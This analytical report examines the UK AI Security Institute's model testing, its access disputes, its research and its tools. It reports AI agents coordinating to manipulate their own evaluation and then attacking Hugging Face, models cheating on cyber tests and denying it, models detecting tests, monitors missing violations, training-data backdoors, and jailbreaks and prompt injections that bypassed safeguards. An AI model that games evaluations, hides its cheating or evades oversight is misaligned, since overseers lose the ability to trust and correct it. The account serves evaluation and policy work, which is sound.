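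One cell has two figures because the institutes published different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks. Their online summary gives 36 per cent, well below the best comparison model, while their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46 per cent, level with that model. The lower figure matches Sonnet's score in the earlier summary, so somebody may have copied it across by mistake.

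Many of the other gaps are small. In the US puzzles, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, or 45 per cent, with a standard error of about eight percentage points by the institutes' formula. The institutes warned that small differences might be noise. Still, o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had, and the institutes singled this out as its one clear advance.

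Only the American biology results are public. Both models performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software.

The clearest finding was that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. The US institute tried public jailbreaks, and most of them worked against the version it tested. The UK institute added private jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses, and that a company may have further defences outside the model.

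Testing an early version of a model leaves more time to fix problems, but the results are less likely to hold for the model that people eventually use. In the o1 test, the institutes received a version that did not have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, which may be why they did not report on its safeguards. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. The results may therefore understate the capabilities of OpenAI's finished product, particularly in software engineering, where the test version scored 17 points below the best comparison model.

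The institutes listed other reasons why they might have underestimated both models. They had limited resources and little time, while users would have months to find better techniques. In the o1 exercise, the institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. On the published evidence, the tests were a useful check that neither model was dramatically more dangerous than its competitors in the areas covered, but they couldn't rule out abilities the testers failed to draw out.

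### Why there are no safety certificates

A model that completes a dangerous task shows that it has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or stopped too soon. This is the main reason UK AISI refuses to certify models. It wrote that the science was too young to give confident assurances that a system is safe, and both it and US AISI warned readers not to treat the o1 results as a sign that the model was fit for release.

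A certificate would also need a pass mark, and in 2024 UK AISI was only beginning to define "capability thresholds", meaning abilities that should trigger extra precautions. If it had certified a model that later caused harm, it would have shared the blame for a launch it had no power to stop. It described its work as a "secondary check" and offered its feedback without any guarantee of accuracy.

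The institute keeps its testing methods confidential because developers who knew a test's details could train a model to do well on it. It also withholds companies' proprietary information and anything that touches on national security. Staff use code names for each company and pre-release test, and only people on a named list can see the material. In both joint exercises, the UK institute withheld its biology findings.

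These reasons are convincing for biology results, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone make a weapon. They are weaker reasons for refusing to list which models the institute tested before release. Companies sometimes publish that information themselves, as Anthropic did, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it. The institute is more likely to be concerned that a list would also show which companies had refused, because it needs their goodwill. But the MPs wanted that information in 2024.

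### The White House request of 2026

Until 2026 the arguments about access were mostly between the institute and the companies. That September the US government became the obstacle.

The first sign came when Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

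Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said it made the request "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

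A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. It is less clear what OpenAI did. Stan wrote that both companies declined to comment.

The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay can have much the same effect as a permanent ban. Standard tests take one to two weeks, so if an American review lasted until launch day, the British testers would have no time to test the model before release. Once a model is on general sale, they can test it as any customer could, but without the special versions they want. They could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because it was available only to American organisations.

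On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, called the change a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

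The episode showed that the institute needed the consent of each developer and, in effect, of the developer's home government. It had no legal power over either, a weakness that the companies' cooperation had hidden. The official's reasoning was close to the Bletchley text, which had put each government in charge of models developed in its own country. A British law requiring access might have helped with products sold in the UK, but probably not with a model that its developer offered only to Americans. It would also have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

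However, the policy changed back in less than three weeks, without a new law, while Britain was objecting to it. This suggests that the arrangement was worth something to the companies or to Washington, though it is hard to judge how much because neither government seems to have explained the decision. British diplomacy may have worked, the companies may have asked for the change, or US agencies may have finished their reviews. In that last case, the same delay could return with the next important model.

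Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted and should build up work that does not depend on it. The Telegraph's report covered only what companies were allowed to share. But the institute has since had access to at least one unreleased model. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had been unable to get in September.

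## Did the tests change what companies and governments did?

OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they strengthened their safeguards because of flaws that government testers found. In their accounts, neither company mentions delaying or cancelling a release. The British government has cited the UK institute's work when warning businesses and calling for international rules, but it had other reasons to act. Most of what it has announced is advice, money and diplomacy.

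### The flaws and the fixes

In his review of 2025, Beaumont wrote that working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological misuse had "revealed dozens of vulnerabilities". These included universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of just one. He added that such work drove "concrete mitigations" but gave no examples. The companies had published examples three months earlier, in two posts on 12 September 2025.

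According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute began trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response to some of these reports, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for harmful content. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of change or whether it acted on all of them.

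The American institute, CAISI, found two further flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's experts at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then used ChatGPT Agent to help develop an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

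Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic listed five examples of their findings.

| What the testers found | Who found it | What the company did | Effect on a release |
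|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Fixed them within one business day | None; the product was already public |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK institute | Made several kinds of fix, number not given | Safeguards changed before launch; no delay mentioned |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's early classifiers | CAISI or UK institute | Patched them | No delay mentioned |
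| A universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection missed | CAISI or UK institute | Restructured its safeguards | No delay mentioned |
| Ways of disguising harmful requests | CAISI or UK institute | Improved detection | No delay mentioned |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | CAISI or UK institute | Improved its filters | No delay mentioned |
| A universal jailbreak produced by an automated system | CAISI or UK institute | Was still working on it in September 2025 | No delay mentioned |

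These accounts are compatible with Beaumont's "dozens", which implies at least 24 flaws, but they don't confirm it. If the UK institute sent OpenAI 15 reports with one flaw in each, at least nine more flaws would have to come from Anthropic, which gave no total. The claim is plausible because several of Anthropic's examples cover more than one flaw and Beaumont was writing three months later.

It is less clear which institute deserves the credit. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, attributed the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, done in partnership with the UK institute. Beaumont did not mention CAISI when he described the fixes. Anthropic referred mostly to "government red-teamers", so outsiders cannot divide its five examples between the two institutes. Adding up the achievements each institute claims will therefore count some fixes twice.

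The companies were not neutral, because both had reason to stay on good terms with the two governments. They also published their posts on the same day as the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which directed readers to them. Still, the posts contain some embarrassing admissions. Anthropic wrote that one jailbreak had exposed a weakness too general to patch, which it would have little reason to make up. The posts are better evidence than the institute's own review, because the companies know what they changed.

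It is harder to say how much safer the products became. OpenAI reported that the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for trying. But OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures. The testers also had help that criminals would lack, including details of how the safeguards worked and accounts that OpenAI's systems would not ban. Criminals would have struggled to find some of these flaws, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than one might infer from the number of reports.

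### Did any test hold up a release?

OpenAI described its work with the UK institute as a continuing effort to improve its safeguards, not tied to any one launch. The testing began about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out in July 2025, so the institute influenced the released product, though it may not have affected the release date.

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 even though the institutes had bypassed its safeguards. Competing models had similar weaknesses, so Anthropic had less reason to withhold its own.

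A company might delay a product quietly without explaining why, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that the tests have never caused a delay. Delays are also a poor measure of the tests' success, because a company may not need one if its engineers can fix a flaw in a day.

Testing after release can still help, as CAISI showed with ChatGPT Agent, but users are exposed to any flaw until somebody finds it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* made a similar point about Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute could not get in September 2026. A later review could still uncover problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

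### Warnings and new measures in 2026

In their first-year review, Ilott and Leung argued that testing gives governments a basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. A government decision based on a particular test would be evidence for this.

The nearest example is a letter about cyber attacks that two ministers sent to British business leaders in April 2026. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and gave advice that businesses could ignore. The government's announcement, reproduced in wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited the institute's recent analysis of what models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do. It also said the letter followed news that some new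 models could find vulnerable defences at unprecedented speed. The institute's analysis therefore seems to have supported a warning that ministers already had reason to give.

The government announced a wider set of measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would use frontier AI more to find weaknesses in its own systems, after two pilots helped identify and fix over 1,000 of them. It would also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, on the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and on the risk that autonomous systems might escape human oversight.

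Under this plan, the institute was testing the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The case for the measures rested on general statements about increasingly powerful AI, and in much of the plan the government promised only to consider measures. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies not to release any system whose risks they could not control, but the government did not announce a power to stop them.

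In December the National Cyber Security Centre published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations. Burnham told MPs, in the transcript published by Byrne, that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This strong evidence did not come from the institute's tests, so the centre would probably have issued a similar warning without them.

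### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a letter about AI companies using AI to build their next models. It combined the institute's test results with figures from the companies and other evaluators.

The companies had already handed some of their research to AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reported that each OpenAI researcher now directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that models were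 improving about twice as fast as before.

People were struggling to supervise all this work. ai-monitor reported that about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, but people read only about 50. The letter also described an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

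The institute's own tests suggested that using AI to supervise AI would not yet solve the problem. Its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour for known violations of safety rules. It missed 19 per cent of them, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. One would expect the extra information to help, so the result is worrying for companies that rely on such monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested, although the researchers had tried to disguise this. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which also weakens the institute's other findings.

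The institute also reported that AI was improving faster at hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That change raises yearly growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since then had improved even faster.

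De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain". Press coverage left out some of this caution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed to the letter the view that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words, just after reading out a passage in which the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement.

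Faisal, Woollacott and ai-monitor reported the directors' findings but no requests to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute discussed possible actions in a separate explainer, *Technical primer*, which it published on the same day as the letter. The primer covers what developers could do about the automation of AI research and what evidence would help governments and the public track it.

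### Burnham's response

Burnham released the letter on 30 November and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be settled while Britain led the G20 in 2027:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
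- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The Prime Minister's Office gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. His office mentioned £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-based cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That money was already in the Budget, so it cannot have been a response to the letter.

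The rest of the plan was also well advanced before the letter arrived. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda. He received the letter only a day before he spoke, and he told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" first, crediting the institute, the heads of AI companies and other world leaders. The company heads had told him they were becoming worried themselves. Byrne pointed out that the principles echoed a report he and other MPs had published two weeks earlier. A cyber attack, probably AI-assisted, had also just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

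Burnham's office said he had spoken to the institute over the preceding days, so these private conversations may have influenced him more than the letter did. He called the institute "a global asset" and used its conclusion to explain to MPs why he was speaking out.

### How much would have happened anyway?

Companies had many testers besides the institutes. OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and also used other outside partners. Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting flaws, and its *Voluntary commitments* names METR as an outside evaluator alongside the two institutes. Apollo Research, another non-profit, also tests frontier models. Other testers would therefore have found some of the flaws that the institutes found.

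An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an institute finds 24 flaws and the company fixes 75 per cent of them, which is 18. If other testers would have found half of those anyway, the institute deserves credit for nine. In general:

fixes to credit = flaws found × share fixed × (1 − share that others would have found)

| Share that others would have found | Fixes to credit |
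|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 3.6 |

The answer varies by a factor of four across the rows, although the institute did the same work in each. The share of flaws that others would have found is the only number in the formula that nobody can look up, whereas a company could count the flaws reported to it and the flaws it fixed.

The formula assumes that the company is equally likely to fix every flaw, which may be wrong. In the middle row, only the institute would have found 12 of the 24 flaws, and these may be unusually difficult. The institute would get credit for six fixes instead of nine if all six unfixed flaws were in this group, and for 12 if others would have found all six. The formula also treats every flaw as equally serious and leaves out the benefit of finding a flaw earlier than somebody else would have.

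Companies could estimate the share of flaws that testing missed by having two teams test the same safeguards separately and comparing the flaws each team found. Both teams would need to finish before the company fixed anything, because a team can't find a flaw that has already been fixed. Neither company's post includes such a comparison.

The best evidence that an institute made a difference is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two flaws that were still there after OpenAI had tested and released the product. Somebody else, possibly a criminal, might have found them later. But the discovery depended on skill in cybersecurity and machine learning, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it needed secret information, so a good private team could perhaps have made it.

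Secret knowledge helps testers judge whether an answer is dangerous, as DSIT argued in 2023, but it helps them less in finding a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that governments bring expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might operate. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Much of what that agency knows is secret, so a non-profit could hardly have taken its place. But the agency isn't an AI safety institute, which suggests that a company can sometimes get a government's help without one.

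The institutes may also have had better access than a private tester would get. Anthropic, for example, gave government testers live scores from its classifiers. Companies may trust a government body more than a contractor because it does not compete with them or work for their rivals, though they could offer a contractor the same access under a confidentiality agreement.

On the published evidence, others would probably have found a large share of the common jailbreaks, which many people look for, but a smaller share of the flaws that took months of work with special access to find. Anthropic similarly wrote that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler attacks. The institutes' most valuable contribution to the companies may therefore be a small number of difficult findings, such as the jailbreak that made Anthropic restructure its safeguards.

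There is no equivalent calculation for the government's decisions. Without the institute, Burnham would still have had the attack on the pensions department, the cyber agency's reports and the companies' own figures, so he would probably have strengthened Britain's cyber defences anyway. The institute probably had more influence on his warning about losing control of AI. Without it, he would have heard similar concerns from the companies' heads, but they have a commercial interest in how governments respond, and he would have had no technical staff of his own to check their claims.

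## How good is the institutes' research, and who uses their tools?

The papers behind the UK institute's 2025 review support most of what Beaumont wrote about them. The main exception is the claim to have identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, a figure that counts successful attacks rather than separate flaws. Some users of the institute's testing software have publicly explained why they chose it. The institute's figures on AI progress are harder to assess, because outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests and newer results overtook some of the figures within months.

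### The persuasion study

Beaumont singled out the institute's first paper in the journal *Science*, a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. The study's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reported 76,977. The researchers studied how a chatbot's ability to change political opinions is affected by the size of the model, how its developer trained it, what it knows about the person, and how it argues.

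The participants were British adults recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. They rated how far they agreed with a political opinion, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to take. They then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

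A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. The most effective style of argument was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

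When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from evidence, only 62 per cent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. An AI model did most of the checking, but on a sample of claims its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

This is strong evidence about people who agree to a long political conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues were unsure how many people would have one outside a survey. They also didn't directly compare AI with human campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research for this gap. It compares AI with ordinary campaign advertisements and concludes that AI could be a powerful alternative, which adds to the institute's concern.

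The AI Security Institute was less careful when it summarised the study in its Frontier AI Trends Report, where it wrote that persuasiveness rises with scale for both open-source and proprietary models. The paper found a reliable link only for the open-source models, which the researchers had all trained the same way. For models that developers had trained by their own methods, the estimate was a rise of 0.3 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 1.9. The Trends Report also lists scale among the factors that make models less accurate, but in the paper the larger open-source models were more accurate.

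### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. The attacker may want to create a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

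The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. In smaller experiments, the researchers taught existing models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the percentage.

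Beaumont fairly described the study as showing how "even tiny corruptions can propagate through training". But he put it under a heading about finding and helping to fix critical vulnerabilities, and the study did not fix any. Souly and colleagues also wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the safety training companies do later. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. Making a model produce gibberish is also a simple goal, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more documents.

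Anthropic's researchers designed and ran the main experiment, and Souly, who was at the institute, did most of the smaller ones. Researchers from the institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the early tests that suggested the idea.

### What the 62,000 "vulnerabilities" were

The third study was a public competition run by the company Gray Swan. Beaumont wrote that it had "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in March and April 2025 to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14.

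Just over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded. If ten people fooled the same assistant with the same trick, the total rose by ten, although they had found only one weakness. Contestants had a reason to repeat attacks that worked, since some of the $171,800 in prizes depended on the number of successful attacks. One attack could be reused by changing only the harmful task. It worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58 per cent of the scenarios, so it could have added about 25 to the total from that model alone.

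The paper doesn't count distinct flaws, and the number would depend on the definition. If a flaw is one model failing in one scenario, 22 models and 44 scenarios allow at most 968, so the total of 62,000 is at least 64 times too high. A count of causes could be higher, because some of those failures probably had several, or lower if many models shared the same weakness. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark after a stricter automated check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which they removed duplicates before choosing attacks for the benchmark.

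"Across sectors" also needs care, because the bank, hospital and shop systems were simulations. Nobody found 62,000 holes in the software of real businesses.

Beaumont could have used smaller numbers to make a stronger claim. Every model broke its rules in every scenario, and when the researchers reused the best attacks, most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks hidden in material the agent was reading, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27 per cent of sessions, compared with 6 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. More capable models were not much more resistant to attack. The institute deserves part of the credit because it co-sponsored the competition with several AI companies, organised the judging with its American counterpart and helped write the paper.

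### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report, published in December 2025, combines results from two years of the institute's tests. It covers hacking, chemistry and biology, software work, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model. A model that succeeded in three of the ten runs scored 30 per cent on that task, and the institute averaged these scores across tasks.

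Most of the capability charts show the best score so far. If three successive models score 20, 15 and 40 per cent, the line goes 20, 20, 40. This is a reasonable way to show what the most capable model at each date could do, but the line can never fall, and it leaves out the scores of weaker models.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
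| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | up to 60% above |
| Time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

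Some of these results are less impressive or precise than they look. The experts in biology scored only 38 per cent, so a model that beat them by 60 per cent scored about 61 per cent. The self-replication figure comes from 11 of the institute's 20 tasks, and models did worst at the later steps, such as copying themselves onto new computers. The jailbreak comparison involves only two models, and the institute's experts got past the safeguards of both. In its summary, the AI Security Institute defined an "apprentice" as someone with less than a year of experience, but in its glossary it defined one as someone with one to three years.

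Outsiders cannot check most of this. The institute did not name the models or companies in its charts, and it withheld details of its high-risk tasks. Developers therefore cannot dispute a score with their own test results, and independent researchers cannot rerun the tests or judge whether the tasks are as hard as labelled. The institute left out the names to show trends without ranking companies, but its 2026 publications often name models. Readers can check the parts that rest on published papers or outside data, such as the persuasion results and the comparison of open and closed models.

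### How quickly the figures aged

The Trends Report included an eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks, which the institute later cut to 4.7 months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even this faster trend predicted.

Other groups found similar doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months since 2024, after testing with ten professional security experts. METR's figures for software tasks imply about 4.2 months. The three estimates use different tasks and models, so their rough agreement supports the institute's trend better than its own data alone.

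The results on longer attacks changed even more. In December 2025 the institute wrote that models still struggled with its "cyber ranges", networks of computers on which an attacker must complete many steps in a row. By May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges in use. It completed one, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in six of ten attempts, and the other, which no model had solved before, in three. Neither range had active defenders, so these results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

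Closed models' lead over open-weight ones, which anyone can download, also seems to have shrunk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published by NIST, put American models about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but it covered more than hacking.

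### Problems with the tests

In each of the tests behind its doubling times, the institute limits a model to reading and writing 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of words. This keeps results comparable from year to year but understates what a model can do with a higher limit. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a result. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. The institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them.

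In a later post, the UK AI Security Institute reported that raising such limits changes how fast AI appears to improve, as well as how capable it looks. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the testers' choices. The institute replies that the direction of change is the same under every method it tried, and that it is building harder tests.

Cheating can inflate scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks in July 2026 cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get full marks without having the skill the task is meant to measure. Some earlier scores may therefore be too high, even though the token limit makes others too low. The institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what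 an agent did during a test instead of relying on its score.

Comparisons between countries raise further problems. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code through flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. However, the testers had switched off safeguards on the American models that ordinary users cannot switch off, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging what the models can do than for judging what a criminal could get from each of them today. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability also relied on a single benchmark.

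### How Inspect works

Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, divides a test into three parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the software's documentation, explains them with short puzzles about who knows what:

1. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. In one puzzle, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the question is where she will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry".
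2. The solver gets an answer from the model. It can simply send the question. In the example, it also tells the model to reason step by step and then to criticise and improve its first answer.
3. The scorer compares the model's answer with the correct one. The model may write a whole sentence instead of one word, so the example uses a second model to judge whether the answer is right.

Inspect logs everything that happens during a test. To test another company's model, the user runs the same file with a different model name. In tests of agents, the model usually works inside a "sandbox", an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute released a separate set of tools for building sandboxes.

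Because the parts are separate, a researcher can keep the same questions and scoring and change only the solver. If the score jumps, the model had abilities that the first solver did not bring out.

### Who uses it

Beaumont called Inspect and its companion tools the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools. He gave no usage figures and named no users, but several users have said publicly that they use them.

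The fullest account is Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo had its own software and was reluctant to give it up, because moving its tests could take weeks and it would lose control over the design. It also disliked that Inspect did less to catch certain programming errors. After a three-month trial, Apollo decided to build all its new tests in Inspect. It praised the developers, who sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it, and wanted a common format so that groups could share tests.

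The UK AI Security Institute later made this endorsement sound slightly stronger than it was. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says that Apollo switched to Inspect, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes. Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add those features in future.

METR also switched to Inspect. It announced the move in the documentation for *Vivaria*, the software it had built for itself, and recommended that new projects use Inspect as well. METR's newer platform, *Hawk*, runs Inspect tests on many cloud computers at once. Replacing software that works takes a lot of work, so these two decisions are much better evidence of quality than a count of downloads would be.

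At least one other government body, CAISI, uses Inspect. NIST reported that CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 with Inspect's built-in agent. The evidence that AI companies use Inspect is weaker. Inspect can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that does not mean those companies use it themselves.

Outside groups such as Transluce and Fulcrum Research have also built additions to Inspect. Several other additions come from Meridian Labs, but these are weaker evidence of outside interest because its founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect while at the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praised the tools' adoption by safety non-profits around the world, but their linked source was the institute's own post.

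Inspect Evals is a separate library of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described it as a community-contributed collection that the institute had developed with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It grew from dozens of tests in November 2024 to more than 200 by June 2026. The institute pays Arcadia Impact to maintain it, according to an online comment by Jay, who is in charge of the library's technology and standards. If that contract ended, volunteers would have to keep the tests working as models and software changed.

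### The 2026 playbook and a failure of containment

In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that support AI testing. It covers how to isolate untrusted code, track the cost of calls to AI companies' models, give researchers computing power and run very large open-weight models. Other evaluators had mostly built such systems from scratch. The institute published the code for some parts and only described others.

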